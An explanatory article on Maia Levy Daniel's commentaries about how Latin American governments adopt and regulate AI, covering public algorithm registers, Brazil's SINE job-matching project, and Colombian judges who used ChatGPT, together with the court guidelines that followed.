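# Maia Levy Daniel on algorithmic accountability and public-sector AI in Latin America

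## Who is Maia Levy Daniel, and which government systems is she writing about?

Maia Levy Daniel is a specialist in technology policy and regulation who trained as a lawyer in Argentina. She writes about how Latin American governments use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and mainly argues that governments should justify an AI system before adopting it. Public bodies in the region already use such systems to predict crime, search case law and decide which households get help first, but public information about them is patchy.

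### Career and writings

Levy Daniel earned a law degree and a master's in public policy at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Argentina, then an LL.M. (a postgraduate law degree) at Harvard, according to her Tech Policy Press contributor page. She has also been Director of Research and Public Policy at Centro Latam Digital in Mexico. Her byline listed her as a research affiliate at the Center of Technology and Society (CETyS) at Argentina's Universidad de San Andrés in July 2023, and as a research associate there in February 2025. Whether she still holds that post in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

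Much of her other work concerns online platforms and content moderation. With Amanda Menking, Marlyn Savio and Jean Claffey, she co-edited *Trust, Safety, and the Internet We Share*, a collection on the people and practices that protect users from abuse online. A disclaimer under her 2025 commentary also links her to the Trust and Safety Foundation, which works in that field. It separates her opinions from the foundation's but doesn't give her role there.

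Her argument about governments and AI rests mainly on four texts. Three appeared in Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, and the latest at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Each takes up a different question:

- July 2022: what should a government show before it adopts an AI system?
- April 2023: what should follow from the case of the Colombian judges who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot?
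- July 2023, *AI Regulation in Latin America Requires a Thoughtful Process*: how should countries in the region go about regulating AI?
- February 2025, *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*: what can cooperation between governments add to national AI laws?

All four are short commentaries that give reasons and recommendations, not empirical studies or draft laws. Evidence on how many systems exist, where, and for what purpose has to come from other researchers.

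### Automated decisions and the duties around them

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or gives officials a score or recommendation to base decisions on. Suppose a city has money for 1,000 rent subsidies and receives 4,000 applications. Software pulls each household's income, size and employment record from government databases, turns them into points, and ranks the households by need. An official signs the list and the city pays the top 1,000. Ana, an applicant, lost her job in March, but the employment database still lists her as employed. The error lowers her score enough to put her in 1,150th place, so she gets no subsidy.

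The system still fits the definition despite the official's signature, because the official relied on the score. It also fits whether the points come from a machine-learning model, which derives its weights from past data, or from a formula that a civil servant typed into a spreadsheet. Ana's outdated record is also a realistic fault. García (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the State*, a study for the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, reported that governments in the region struggle with fragmented databases, mismatched computing systems and agencies that understand the same data differently.

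Part of what the city owes Ana and everyone else on the list is algorithmic transparency, which means disclosing that the system exists, why the city chose it, how it works and what it does. The city might publish which databases the system uses, the points for each item and the share of subsidies that went to single parents. Ana could then work out that her employment record pushed her down the list, but disclosure wouldn't change her place on it.

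A human rights impact assessment is a structured study of whose rights a system could affect, how severely, and what would prevent or repair the harm. It is most useful before launch. City staff who carried one out would look for people whose records are out of date, such as those who have just lost work. They would note that a wrong rank can leave a family without a home, and they might add a phone call to every household within 200 places of the cut-off. That call would have reached Ana, but not someone whose record was wrong in a way that nobody foresaw.

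That person needs redress, meaning a way to contest a decision, have it corrected and receive compensation. Ana brings her dismissal letter, the city recalculates her score, and she receives the months of subsidy she missed. But the database has not changed, so the next applicant with an outdated record is no better off.

Algorithmic accountability is the duty of those who use a system to explain it, answer for its effects and face consequences when it does harm. In Ana's city, a named official or office would have to answer to her, the council or a judge for a ranking that relied on old records, and would face consequences if staff had known of the fault and done nothing. A city can publish every weight in its formula without making anyone answerable for the results. Accountability still depends on at least some transparency, because a council cannot hold anyone to account for a system it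 has never heard of.

Human rights law already supports several of these duties. García, drawing on an analysis that Alimonti and de Alcântara wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, described states' duties under the American Convention on Human Rights and the Protocol of San Salvador, which covers economic and social rights. Before adopting an AI system, a state must assess its effect on human rights. Decisions that involve AI must be transparent and open to meaningful participation, and someone must oversee the system in use. These duties still apply when a state buys the software from a company, and they extend to the terms of contracts and licences. Both treaties are decades older than these systems, so the specific duties are lawyers' interpretations of general rights, and a government could dispute how much detail they demand. However, the treaties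 bind the states that have joined them, unlike the many statements of ethical principles on AI, which García pointed out are not binding.

### How far governments use such systems

The main regional figures come from Systems of Public Algorithms, a project that the School of Government at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá launched in March 2025. In *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0*, Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) recorded 772 AI systems as of May 2025, in 25 countries plus Puerto Rico and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Colombia had 259, Brazil 122 and Mexico 109. Of the 772 systems, 544 were in operation, 97 were pilots and 42 had stopped permanently or temporarily. The researchers could not establish the status of the other 89, but counted them among the report's 730 "active" systems.

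The numbers have risen since. In February 2026, project director Gutiérrez (2026) reported in *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados* that 721 systems were in operation. In March 2026, around the project's first anniversary, the Universidad de los Andes announced a total of more than 1,000 documented systems in 27 countries.

The share of systems devoted to policing or public services depends on how the systems are classified. The researchers classified the 730 systems from May 2025 both by the type of public body that runs them and by the type of task they help with. In February 2026, Gutiérrez classified the 721 systems in operation by the sector of government they serve.

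| Sorted by | Systems | Policing, justice and enforcement | Services and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body (May 2025) | 730 | Public order and security 17% | General public services 32%, health not given as a share, social protection 3% |
| Task (May 2025) | 730 | Enforcement 41% | Public services and engagement 25%, adjudication of benefits or rights 2% |
| Sector (February 2026) | 721 | Citizen security 23%, justice 18% | Health 9%, education 6%, social inclusion 3% |

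Some of these labels are misleading. "General public services" is a heading from a United Nations classification of government functions. It mostly covers central state institutions, such as legislatures and finance ministries, so the 32% does not measure services to the public. "Public order" includes courts, prisons and fire brigades as well as police. The 41% for enforcement refers to a type of task, which tax inspectors perform as well as police officers. The closest figure for policing is the 23% (163 systems) for citizen security, the usual Latin American term for policing and crime prevention. For public services, the closest figure is the 25% in the task-based sorting.

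Systems like the one that ranked Ana look rare on any of these measures. Bodies responsible for social protection ran 23 of the 730 systems, and 22 of the 721 served social inclusion. But the number of systems does not indicate how many people they affect, because a single score can rank every poor household in a country. Gutiérrez and colleagues gave a lower-stakes example. National public bodies in Colombia have 24 separate chatbots, while Argentina's national government has one, Tina, which handles more than 446 procedures for 55 agencies.

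### How the researchers counted, and what they missed

The team worked from public information, searching the websites of public bodies, existing lists of government algorithms in six countries, international databases of tools for courts and parliaments, company reports, the press, academic articles and the publications of civil society groups. They covered national and local bodies and all branches of government, and described each system by 25 characteristics. About 38% of the 772 systems had not appeared in any earlier list.

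This kind of method depends on what governments, companies or journalists have published. The researchers acknowledged that the countries where they found the most systems are also countries where universities, civil society groups or public bodies had already compiled lists. They found one system each in Bolivia, Nicaragua, Barbados, Grenada and Trinidad and Tobago, and warned against concluding that these states have no others. Only 5 of the 721 systems in operation in February 2026 were in defence, because transparency laws usually let governments keep defence matters confidential.

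The number of systems in the database depends heavily on the team's search, as Peru shows. The first version, in March 2025, had 26 Peruvian systems. Two months later the database had 39, thanks to leads from two colleagues in the country. Peru's public sector is very unlikely to have increased its number of AI systems by half in that time. The rise in the regional total from 772 to more than 1,000 likewise includes both new systems and old ones that the team had not found before, so it does not measure the rate of adoption.

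The systems the team counted also don't fully match the automated decision systems that concern Levy Daniel. The regional database covers AI whether or not it plays any part in a decision about a person. At least 148 of the 730 systems were chatbots. The tools that the Universidad de los Andes describes include some that don't rank people, such as a virtual assistant for customers of Bogotá's water company and a search engine for the case law of Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court that deals with crimes from the country's armed conflict. The database would also exclude Ana's case if her city had used a simple sum of points with no AI.

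The project also keeps a second, broader database of automated decision-making systems that covers only Colombia and had 400 entries in May 2025. Of these, 63% used AI and the other 37% used robotic process automation, software that carries out clerical steps by fixed rules. The researchers interpret "automated decision" loosely, since they counted chatbots here too, but the Colombian figures suggest that a survey limited to AI misses a good deal of government automation.

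Short-lived projects cause a further difficulty. Derechos Digitales commissioned ten case studies of AI in government, and García said that many of the policies its team first identified had already ended, either because the money ran out after a pilot or because a new administration had other priorities. Gutiérrez's figures for February 2026 fit that account. Of the 929 systems whose status he knew, 76 had been suspended or discontinued and another 53 were pilots that had never moved to full use, together about one in seven.

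### What outsiders can find out

Most of the systems work out of public view. Of the 730 that Gutiérrez and colleagues analysed, 540 served dealings within or between public bodies and 256 served dealings with citizens; some did both. Yet 54% processed personal data, and the researchers could not tell whether another 17% did. A system may therefore produce output about a person who has never used it.

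Even when outsiders know that a system exists, they seldom learn what it cost or whether it worked. In the Colombian database, the researchers found public information on the source of funding for 13% of systems, on the amount invested for 28% and on results for 23%. Gutiérrez found the same gaps when he examined 83 public algorithm registers around the world, which are published lists of the automated systems a government uses. The registers commonly give a system's name, its purpose and the office responsible. They mostly leave out costs, purchasing, audits, results and effects on people.

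García's colleagues filed formal requests for information about how officials used the systems and what data went into them, and the replies often came late or incomplete. Some officials were reluctant to take part.

In September 2025 Chile's Transparency Council, the state body that oversees access to public information, examined systems similar to Ana's. These were automated and semi-automated systems in central government that influence who receives subsidies, benefits or public services. The council also checked how far agencies followed its recommendations on algorithmic transparency. It found gaps in what the public could learn about these systems, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

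## What should a government show before it adopts an AI system?

Governments have usually committed to an AI system by the time outsiders ask what it cost or whether it worked. In *How Does the Public Sector Identify Problems It Tries to Solve*, Levy Daniel (2022) argued that officials should justify using AI, in detail and in public, before they decide to adopt it.

### The questions in order

Levy Daniel argues against technosolutionism, the habit of treating technology as the answer before anyone has identified the problem. She first asks whether the government has identified the problem correctly and whether its solution is the best one for that problem. She expands these two questions into five over the rest of the article.

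1. Is there a real problem? Officials have to name it before they name a tool.
2. What other solutions exist? Governments find AI so appealing, she says, that they adopt it without looking for alternatives.
3. What evidence shows that AI would work better than those alternatives?
4. Is the cost justified? AI systems are expensive and taxpayers pay for them, so a government that picks a dearer or riskier option owes a detailed explanation.
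5. How will the government protect people's rights, including privacy, equality and freedom from discrimination?

Levy Daniel concludes that governments should not consider using AI for their decisions until they have answered all of these questions. Human rights lawyers ask similar questions when they test a measure for necessity and proportionality, two of the principles García used to assess government systems. Levy Daniel's questions also cover money. She recommends a guide from the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence, which has a section on judging whether AI suits a given problem, but she doesn't supply a form of her own.

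### Public reasons, speed and the word "AI"

Levy Daniel wants transparency to be mandatory because citizens cannot challenge a justification they have never seen. She says citizens have a right to know how officials conceived and designed a system, why they chose the technology and what risks it carries. This requires more than publishing code or a list of variables. The AI Now Institute (2023), a US research organisation, likewise reported that governments are often opaque about whether and why they use algorithms in public services.

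A government can publish its reasons for adopting an AI system without revealing the supplier's trade secrets. Colombia's prosecutors use Fiscal Watson, an IBM product that links similar criminal complaints. Mantilla and Camacho (2026) report in *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*, a Derechos Digitales submission to the Organization of American States, that outsiders don't know how it works inside, mainly because of intellectual property. The prosecutors could still publish their reasons for buying it. They would have more trouble providing evidence that the tool works, since they have no mechanism for monitoring and evaluating its efficiency.

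Levy Daniel argues that speed, which officials often use to justify automation, should not come before quality or human rights. She draws on Susser's *Decision Time* (2022), a paper on the ethics of fast automated decisions. Susser argues that faster decisions can replace old norms about how long a judgment should take, change the balance between competing values, and shift burdens from one part of the process to another. For example, a benefits office that cuts approval from a month to a minute may leave wrongly rejected applicants to spend months correcting the mistake.

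Levy Daniel acknowledges that Susser does not claim speed is always bad, but she misquotes one line. Susser wrote that speeding up a decision is not a neutral adjustment "without further implications", and her article replaces "implications" with "explanations". Susser argues that speed has consequences, and Levy Daniel adds the duty to explain them.

More tentatively, she suggests that governments might drop the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". She takes the idea from *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker 2022), which announced that the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law would stop using them. On this view, the terms confuse ordinary people and make it seem that a machine takes decisions for which humans are responsible. People also apply the label loosely. Derechos Digitales studied Paraguay's job portal, EmpleaPy, as a case of government AI, although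 García reported that technical staff had told the researchers it did not use AI yet. Levy Daniel kept "AI" in the titles of her later articles, and a government that renamed its software would still have to answer her five questions.

### The job-matching example

Levy Daniel illustrates the questions with a national government that uses AI to match workers with vacancies and to profile the workers in its databases by their ability to find work again. She calls it a real case but does not name the country.

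The country Levy Daniel describes is very probably Brazil, whose National Employment System (SINE) planned these same two functions under a 2020 agreement with Microsoft. *The National Employment System and automated management of unemployment*, a 2021 study by Bruno, Cardoso and Faltay for Derechos Digitales, described them in terms close to hers and raised the same concerns about data, explanations and rights. The other candidate is Paraguay, which launched a platform with automated matching and profiling in 2017, according to *Automatização e Desemprego* (Bruno, Faltay and Pereira, 2023).

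On the first question, Levy Daniel says the problem would be unemployment, and presumably mismatches in particular fields. SINE also had its own problem, because it served about 15 million workers a year but accounted for only 3.53% of the workers hired into formal jobs in Brazil in 2018. Some of the causes had little to do with software. Bruno and colleagues cite earlier research that attributed the problem to weak national coordination, a lack of suitable targets, uneven staffing and unstable funding. But matching was also at fault, because the portal paired people with vacancies by rigid occupation codes, and employers complained that candidates did not fit the job.

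That mixture of causes is relevant to her second question, about alternatives. Brazil could have loosened the occupation codes, stabilised the funding or paid for more staff to refer people to interviews. Some evidence supported the last option. The Upjohn Institute's *Job-interview referrals by Brazil's National Labor System helps workers find formal-sector jobs* describes an evaluation in which a SINE referral raised the chance of finding a formal job within three months by nearly 20 percentage points. Since referrals already helped people, the government could have asked how to make more of them.

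The evidence for AI came mainly from a trial that Microsoft and the consultancy EloGroup ran in late 2019, using records of sales workers in four areas. Microsoft reported a success rate above 70%. It said that, for workers who had found a job in the past, the algorithm recommended the vacancy that best suited them in seven cases out of ten. In the other three cases, the workers had also found jobs, but the model rated their chances lower.

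This is little evidence of whether the tool would get more people into work. Nobody used it to place a real applicant, so, as Bruno and colleagues pointed out, there was no way to compare it with the existing service. Yet the work plan for the agreement stated that the trial had shown AI could raise SINE's matching potential from a "significantly lower" rate to 70%. Officials also told the researchers that the profiling results "were not as good", but the agreement still included profiling for up to 25 million workers.

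Microsoft supplied the system free of charge, but the ministry had to provide staff, equipment and data. The ministry also took sole responsibility for decisions based on Microsoft's recommendations, while the company guaranteed no results. Free software also weakens the check Levy Daniel has in mind when she appeals to taxpayers. In *Automated decision-making in public administration in Latin America*, Velasco Fuentes and Venturini (2021) noted that private funding keeps such projects out of the budget, so the legislators who approve spending never examine them.

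The main threat to rights came from the algorithm's reliance on past hiring. If it recommends vacancies to people who resemble those hired before, it can pass over young people, women and Black workers, who already have more trouble finding jobs through SINE. Bruno and colleagues found no evidence that the software used race, sex or age in a biased way, but they couldn't get enough detail to rule it out. They acknowledged that the new tool could show some workers more vacancies than the occupation codes did. But workers could apply only for the jobs the tool recommended, and would not know which ones it had left out. When the researchers asked about errors, the ministry replied that it would permit only "positive discriminations" and that people could ignore the recommendations.

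If the ministry had asked itself Levy Daniel's questions, it could have answered the first reasonably well and the fifth in part. It had no good answer to the question about evidence, and that should have been enough to stop at least the profiling tool.

In April 2021, Microsoft announced a tool for staff at SINE offices, but Bruno and colleagues found no later public news of the project when they wrote their 2023 chapter. The agreement was due to run for 27 months, until February 2023. According to Semadesc, a department of the Mato Grosso do Sul state government, SINE vacancies have since moved to the federal government's Digital Work Card app, which alerts workers to jobs that fit their profile and address. It is unconfirmed whether the app uses any of Microsoft's software.

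Other governments in the region also skipped the diagnosis, as Brazil did. Velasco Fuentes and Venturini compared SINE with a child-risk score in Chile, a case-sorting tool at Colombia's Constitutional Court and Uruguay's coronavirus app. They found no prior national assessment that justified any of the four. In most cases, a company or university had proposed a system and the government had reacted. In Chile, the developers adapted a New Zealand model for predicting harm to children, and its main purpose shifted from prevention to deciding where to spend resources. Four cases can't represent a region with hundreds of systems, but they show the pattern Levy Daniel describes, in which governments start with a tool and then define the problem to fit it.

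### Her three cautionary cases

Levy Daniel lists three systems, all from outside Latin America, where she thinks basic questions might have prevented harm.

- **UK visas.** The Home Office used a "visa streaming" algorithm to sort applications from 2015. Levy Daniel writes that a court required the government to suspend it in 2020 over concerns about bias and racism. In fact the Home Office withdrew it that August, after campaigners had sued but before a judge ruled.
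- **Italian teachers.** The Italian government used an algorithm to handle teachers' requests for transfers, without human oversight. It sent teachers to the wrong places, and about 10,000 complained.
- **ShotSpotter in Chicago.** This system uses microphones and software to identify gunfire. Michael Williams spent 11 months in jail on a murder charge that rested on its evidence, until prosecutors concluded that the evidence was insufficient. The Associated Press reported that no outside experts had ever peer-reviewed the algorithm.

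Her first question would probably not have stopped any of these systems, because visa applications, transfer requests and gun crime are all real problems. The questions about evidence and rights would have been more effective. A trial on old transfer requests could have exposed the wrong postings, and a demand for independent testing would have revealed that ShotSpotter had none.

### Two Latin American tests: Sisbén and facial recognition in Buenos Aires

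The analysis below applies Levy Daniel's questions to Colombia's Sisbén and the facial recognition system in Buenos Aires. Her article does not discuss either system, and the analysis is not her own.

Sisbén ranks Colombian households so that social programmes can decide whom to help. Interviewers survey each household, and since 2021 a statistical model has used the answers to estimate how much the household can earn and place it in one of four groups, from extreme poverty to not poor. The system addresses a real problem, because money is limited and many Colombians work informally, so the state has no reliable record of their income. The alternatives include benefits for everyone in a category, such as all children or all old people, which cost more but leave fewer poor families out.

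The weak point is that the National Planning Department has withheld the details of the formula, arguing that people would adjust their answers to qualify. It has some reason to worry, since a suspicious number of scores landed just below the cut-off after local officials learned the first formula in the late 1990s. But a household that can't see how its answers count will struggle to spot a mistake. Levy Daniel's demand for public reasons offers a partial solution, because the department could publish its case for the model, the model's error rates and the groups the model tends to misclassify, while keeping the exact weights private.

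In ruling T-307 of 1999, the Constitutional Court treated a person's inclusion in the Sisbén database as part of the right to control one's personal data. The ruling long predates the present model and did not settle whether the formula should be public. A 2023 law created a universal income register to help direct subsidies. Whether the register has replaced Sisbén by late 2026 is unconfirmed.

Buenos Aires began using facial recognition to find fugitives in April 2019. The software compared faces from the city's cameras with a national list of wanted people and alerted police to a match. Finding fugitives is a legitimate aim, but the list contained errors. That year police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because someone had entered his identity number in the record of another man with the same name. A more accurate camera would not have helped him. Correcting the list was an obvious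 alternative, or at least a first step, and asking her second question would have drawn attention to it.

The city stopped using the system during the pandemic in 2020, and digital rights groups challenged it in court. The litigation revealed that the city had requested data on millions of people from the national identity registry, although the wanted list held only tens of thousands of names. In September 2022 Judge Elena Liberatori ruled that the city had put the system into use unconstitutionally, without the oversight the law required. An appeals court upheld the decision in April 2023. The ruling allowed the city to restart the system once proper controls were in place. Whether it has done so by late 2026 is also unconfirmed.

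### How much evidence, and who checks it?

These cases show a gap in Levy Daniel's proposal. She asks for evidence but does not say how much is enough, so Brazil's ministry could have offered its 70% figure as an answer. A stricter rule would require a comparison with the existing service on the result that matters to the public, such as how many people find work within three months. That rule would fit her reasoning, but she doesn't state it.

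She also names no one to check the answers. If the ministry that wants a system also judges the case for it, a weak justification can pass. In Brazil, the council that oversees SINE's funding, which includes workers, employers and government, could have reviewed the AI tools, but Bruno and colleagues found that worker representatives took no part in decisions about them. Publishing the answers lets journalists and researchers criticise them, but they have no power to stop a project. Human rights impact assessments and public registers could make the check more formal.

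Her insistence on settling every question first is harder to defend. A government often can't know whether AI works better until it has tried it, and her wording leaves unclear whether a small trial counts as implementation. Allowing trials seems sensible if a bad result can end the project, but Velasco Fuentes and Venturini found that governments tended to use pilot results to adjust a system rather than to decide whether to keep it. Even a system in regular use can miss its purpose. In Guanajuato, Mexico, software that predicts which pupils will leave school made staff more aware of dropout but did not reduce it, according to Mantilla and Camacho.

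Delay can also hurt people. In April 2020 Brazil launched Emergency Aid, a cash benefit for people who had lost income in the pandemic. More than 22 million people registered through its app within 24 hours, and payments began two days after the launch. A state-owned company selected recipients automatically by comparing government databases, and the programme eventually reached 67.8 million people. A long study of alternatives would have left many of them without money for food.

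Levy Daniel would presumably reply, as she does in the article, that speed should not take priority over quality or rights. Emergency Aid gives her some support. Mantilla and Camacho report that no human supervised the selection and that rejected applicants had no administrative appeal, so they had to go to court. Applicants also had to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means, despite poor phone coverage in some Indigenous and quilombola communities, the latter founded by people who had escaped slavery. The state saved time at the start, but the people it wrongly refused lost time later, which is the shift in burden that Susser describes.

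But in her reply she treats speed and rights as opposing values, although here a fast payment also protected the right to food. Brazil could have paid people quickly and still opened an appeals office in the first week. She does not say in her article whether a government may act first in an emergency and answer the remaining questions later, or how long it should have to answer them.

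## What did she conclude from the Colombian judges who used ChatGPT?

Levy Daniel wrote her five questions for government programmes, but a single official can also adopt AI without a budget or plan. In early 2023, two Colombian judges did this by asking ChatGPT questions and copying its answers into court documents. Levy Daniel (2023) concluded in *The Technosolutionism Trap* that judges should not decide on their own when to use such tools, and that courts should first write guidelines on permitted uses and discuss them with others.

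### The two cases

The first case began when a mother in Cartagena asked her health insurer to waive the fees for her autistic son's therapies and to pay for transport to them. She then filed a *tutela*, a fast court action that protects constitutional rights. A municipal judge ruled in her favour in December 2022. The insurer appealed, and Judge Juan Manuel Padilla upheld the ruling at the end of January 2023.

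Padilla cited the relevant articles of the constitution and a very similar earlier case, and concluded that the fees kept the boy from getting care. He then added four questions that he had put to ChatGPT 3.5, with its answers. They appear in the Constitutional Court's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the judgment that later reviewed his ruling:

- Is an autistic child exempt from fees for therapy?
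- Should courts grant a *tutela* in these cases?
- Is charging the fee a barrier to health care?
- Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases?

ChatGPT replied that a *tutela* would probably succeed if the fees were harming the child's right to health, and answered yes to the other three questions. Padilla justified using ChatGPT by citing a 2022 law that brings information technology into court proceedings. He wrote that he wanted to save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision, and that he had checked the information.

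In the second case, a consortium that provides traffic services in the city of Santa Marta sued the National Police for damages and asked to hold the first hearing in the metaverse, a shared virtual space that people enter as animated avatars. Magistrate María Victoria Quiñones Triana granted the request in an order of 10 February (Tribunal Administrativo del Magdalena, 2023). CriptoNoticias reported that the police and the Ministerio Público, which represents the public interest in court, supported the request.

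The hearing took place five days later in Horizon Workrooms, Meta's software for virtual meetings, and the public could watch on YouTube. According to *Meet Victoria Quiñones, Colombia's new 'metaverse judge'* (Bello, 2023), it was Colombia's first court hearing in the metaverse.

Quiñones asked ChatGPT what an avatar is, how to verify one, and how best to verify the identity of people who join a virtual hearing. She wrote that the answers would help explain the concepts. She defended the virtual format by citing laws that allow technology in court, her tribunal's support for digital transformation, and the format's usefulness for people in different places.

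### Levy Daniel's argument

Levy Daniel mainly objects that both judges asked ChatGPT how to do their jobs, when they could have used it as an aid. Padilla spoke of faster drafting, but he asked whether the boy was exempt and whether a court should grant the claim, which were the issues before him. The criticism fits Quiñones less well because her questions had no bearing on who should win the damages claim, although a judge does have to verify that the person behind an avatar represents a party.

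She also argues that citing a law that allows technology in court does not explain why a judge needs a particular tool for a particular purpose. The law Padilla cited supports her argument because it allows technology only if it is suitable, as the Constitutional Court later pointed out. For the virtual hearing, she asks why an ordinary video call would not have been enough. A video call would also have connected people in different places, and Quiñones did not say where the parties were.

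Levy Daniel suspects that these choices came from the beliefs that AI is more objective than a person and that adopting technology is an achievement in itself. She notes that news reports around the world presented the hearing as a breakthrough for Colombia. She also returns to the cost to taxpayers, but gives no figure for the hearing.

Her last objection is that when a court chooses a private platform, in this case Meta's, it lets the company collect, store and use personal data. Virtual reality can capture more kinds of data than a video call, some of them sensitive. She doesn't show what Meta collected at this hearing. Both parties had agreed to the format, but that doesn't explain why a public court chose Meta's product over the alternatives.

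Levy Daniel doesn't oppose generative AI in the courts, and she accepts that it could help judges manage their heavy caseloads by assisting with research and drafting. This makes the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses harder to draw than she suggests. Padilla's question about earlier Constitutional Court decisions was a research question, and he described the whole exercise as help with drafting. Her proposed guidelines would have to settle such cases, since she wants them to state when judges may use a technology and for what purposes. She wants courts to discuss the guidelines with other affected groups before judges start using the tools.

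### Gutiérrez's analysis

Juan David Gutiérrez, who now directs the regional database of public algorithms, had analysed both cases two months earlier in *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Levy Daniel begins by asking why the judges needed the technology. Gutiérrez concentrates on whether it was reliable and whether the judges understood it, and he concluded that they had treated ChatGPT as an oracle.

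Gutiérrez tested this by repeating Padilla's four questions, and got slightly different answers. When he asked for supporting case law, ChatGPT invented the facts and reasoning of one ruling and cited another that did not exist. Padilla had promised to check the answers, but Gutiérrez found no sign in the text that he had. Gutiérrez also doubted that the tool saved time, since verifying every sentence would use up the hours gained. Padilla had said on the radio that ChatGPT picks the best texts from the internet and compiles them. Gutiérrez saw this misunderstanding as evidence that judges need training in how language models work.

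Gutiérrez proposed four standards: users should understand the tool and its limits, disclose that they used it, mark the text it generated, and check that text against reliable sources. A judge could meet all four and still have no good reason to use the tool, which is the problem Levy Daniel puts first. The two differ only in emphasis, however, because Gutiérrez also wanted courts to prefer safer and more effective tools where they exist, and he too called for guidelines.

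More cases soon followed. *Judges and Magistrates in Peru and Mexico Have ChatGPT Fever* (Gutiérrez, 2023) describes a Peruvian judge who consulted ChatGPT on how to divide child support between two parents in proportion to their incomes. The judge cited only a link to his conversation, which nobody else could open. In Mexico, an electoral magistrate read out ChatGPT's explanation of whom a campaign slogan referred to, to show how a court could give fuller reasons. Levy Daniel mentions the Peruvian case as another in which the judge needed to identify the problem first, after which a calculator would probably have been enough.

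### The Constitutional Court's review

Colombia's Constitutional Court at first passed over the autism case, but selected it in June 2023 after two of its magistrates and the national ombudsman pressed for a review. It took a sworn statement from Padilla and opinions from universities, digital rights groups, OpenAI and Gutiérrez, among others. In March 2024 its staff questioned ChatGPT and found that the answers changed depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge or a student.

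On 2 August 2024 the Court held that Padilla's ruling was valid and had not violated due process. It found that he had stated his position, cited the law and precedent, and resolved the case before he turned to ChatGPT, so the software had not replaced the judge. The order of the ruling's text shows only how Padilla presented his reasoning, but he also testified that he had already decided. The Court's finding counts against both Levy Daniel's suggestion that he asked ChatGPT how to decide and Gutiérrez's view that the answers, which filled two of the ruling's seven pages, were decisive.

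The Court nevertheless found that Padilla had used ChatGPT improperly. He had protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data, but had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility. One of ChatGPT's answers attributed the fee exemption to a 2015 law that approved a national development plan, but the rules were elsewhere. Padilla copied the error into a ruling in which he said he had checked the information.

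The Court's judges also distinguished more sharply than Levy Daniel had between acceptable and unacceptable questions. A judge may ask a general chatbot for descriptive information, such as what autism is or which sources to consult on a child's right to health, if the judge treats the answer as risky, but may not ask it how to resolve a case. Padilla's question about granting the *tutela* is unacceptable by this standard, while his question about precedents is closer to the permitted kind.

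The Court held that a judge who uses AI must disclose it, reproduce the conversation, and explain why the tool was necessary and suitable. The last requirement comes very close to her central demand.

The Court confirmed the fee waiver and widened the boy's transport to cover all medical appointments for his autism. It also set out twelve principles for judges who use AI, including human control and verification, and applied them beyond the parties to this case. It gave the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which administers Colombia's courts, four months to issue guidelines and told it to continue training judges.

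### Which of her demands do court rules now meet?

Colombia's Higher Council of the Judiciary (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura) published its guidelines on 16 December 2024 as *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024). In Brazil, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the judiciary, replaced the country's 2020 rules on AI in the courts with *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Both documents meet several of Levy Daniel's demands, but there is no evidence that her article influenced either. She is not on the Constitutional Court's list of contributors, although Gutiérrez gave the court his opinion. The Colombian council said in August 2024 that the court's judgment supported an approach the council was already developing.

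Colombia largely meets the demand that officials have reasons for using AI before they use it. Before using generative AI, court staff must define the task, consider whether a safer or more reliable tool could do it, and make sure that the AI suits it. These steps resemble Levy Daniel's questions about the problem and the alternatives, applied to one official's work. The council expects staff to explain why they needed AI, but does not require them to publish this analysis. Brazil has no such checklist for individual judges, but its courts must assess the impact of high-risk systems, publish the conclusions, and report what their AI systems cost and achieved.

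Both countries list permitted uses, as she asked, but the lists don't fully settle Padilla's case. The Colombian council bars using AI to solve legal problems or assess evidence, but allows "assistance" with decisions on standardised, recurring legal problems, under special safeguards. Colombian courts decide thousands of health claims a year, so a judge might argue that the autism case qualified. The judge would still have to avoid the free version of a commercial chatbot, which Padilla used.

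In Brazil, judges may not use an outside language model for high-risk tasks, which include deciding how the law applies to particular facts. But producing supporting text on a judge's instructions counts as low risk, and Padilla could have said he did only this.

**Prior discussion.** The Colombian council held workshops with judicial staff, specialists, universities and technology companies. Its account of them does not mention groups that represent litigants. The rules also came after the practice had spread. In a July 2024 survey, about 30% of the judicial staff who responded had already used AI at work. Brazil held a three-day public hearing in September 2024. It also gave civil society two seats on the committee that supervises the rules, with the right to speak but not to vote.

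When AI contributes to a decision on the merits, Colombian judges must name the tool, model and supplier, give the date, explain what they used it for, mark any text it produced and reproduce their instructions. Levy Daniel could examine Padilla's questions only because he had reproduced them. The Brazilian council lets judges choose whether to mention AI in a ruling, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use. Auditors can consult that record, but a litigant may never learn that AI helped write the decision.

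Colombian judges may not enter personal or confidential data into tools that keep it, share it or use it for training. In Brazil, suppliers may not use the courts' data for purposes that the courts have not expressly authorised. These rules on private companies and data address her concern about chatbots better than her concern about Workrooms, because the Colombian agreement covers AI and would not settle whether a court should hold a hearing in virtual reality.

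### What better models change

Levy Daniel's warning about reliability relied partly on OpenAI's 2023 account of ChatGPT's limits. Models have become far more capable since version 3.5, so neither Padilla's mistaken law nor the rulings from Gutiérrez's test show how often a court would get a wrong answer in late 2026. A current model's error rate on questions of Colombian law, with and without access to an official case-law database, would be the useful figure, but it is unconfirmed. The Colombian council expects specialised sources and human supervision to partly or completely overcome some of the limitations.

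A lower error rate would also make it less likely that checking the output adds to a judge's workload, a worry the Constitutional Court shared with Gutiérrez. If the answers are nearly always right and link to their sources, checking takes less time and the judge saves more.

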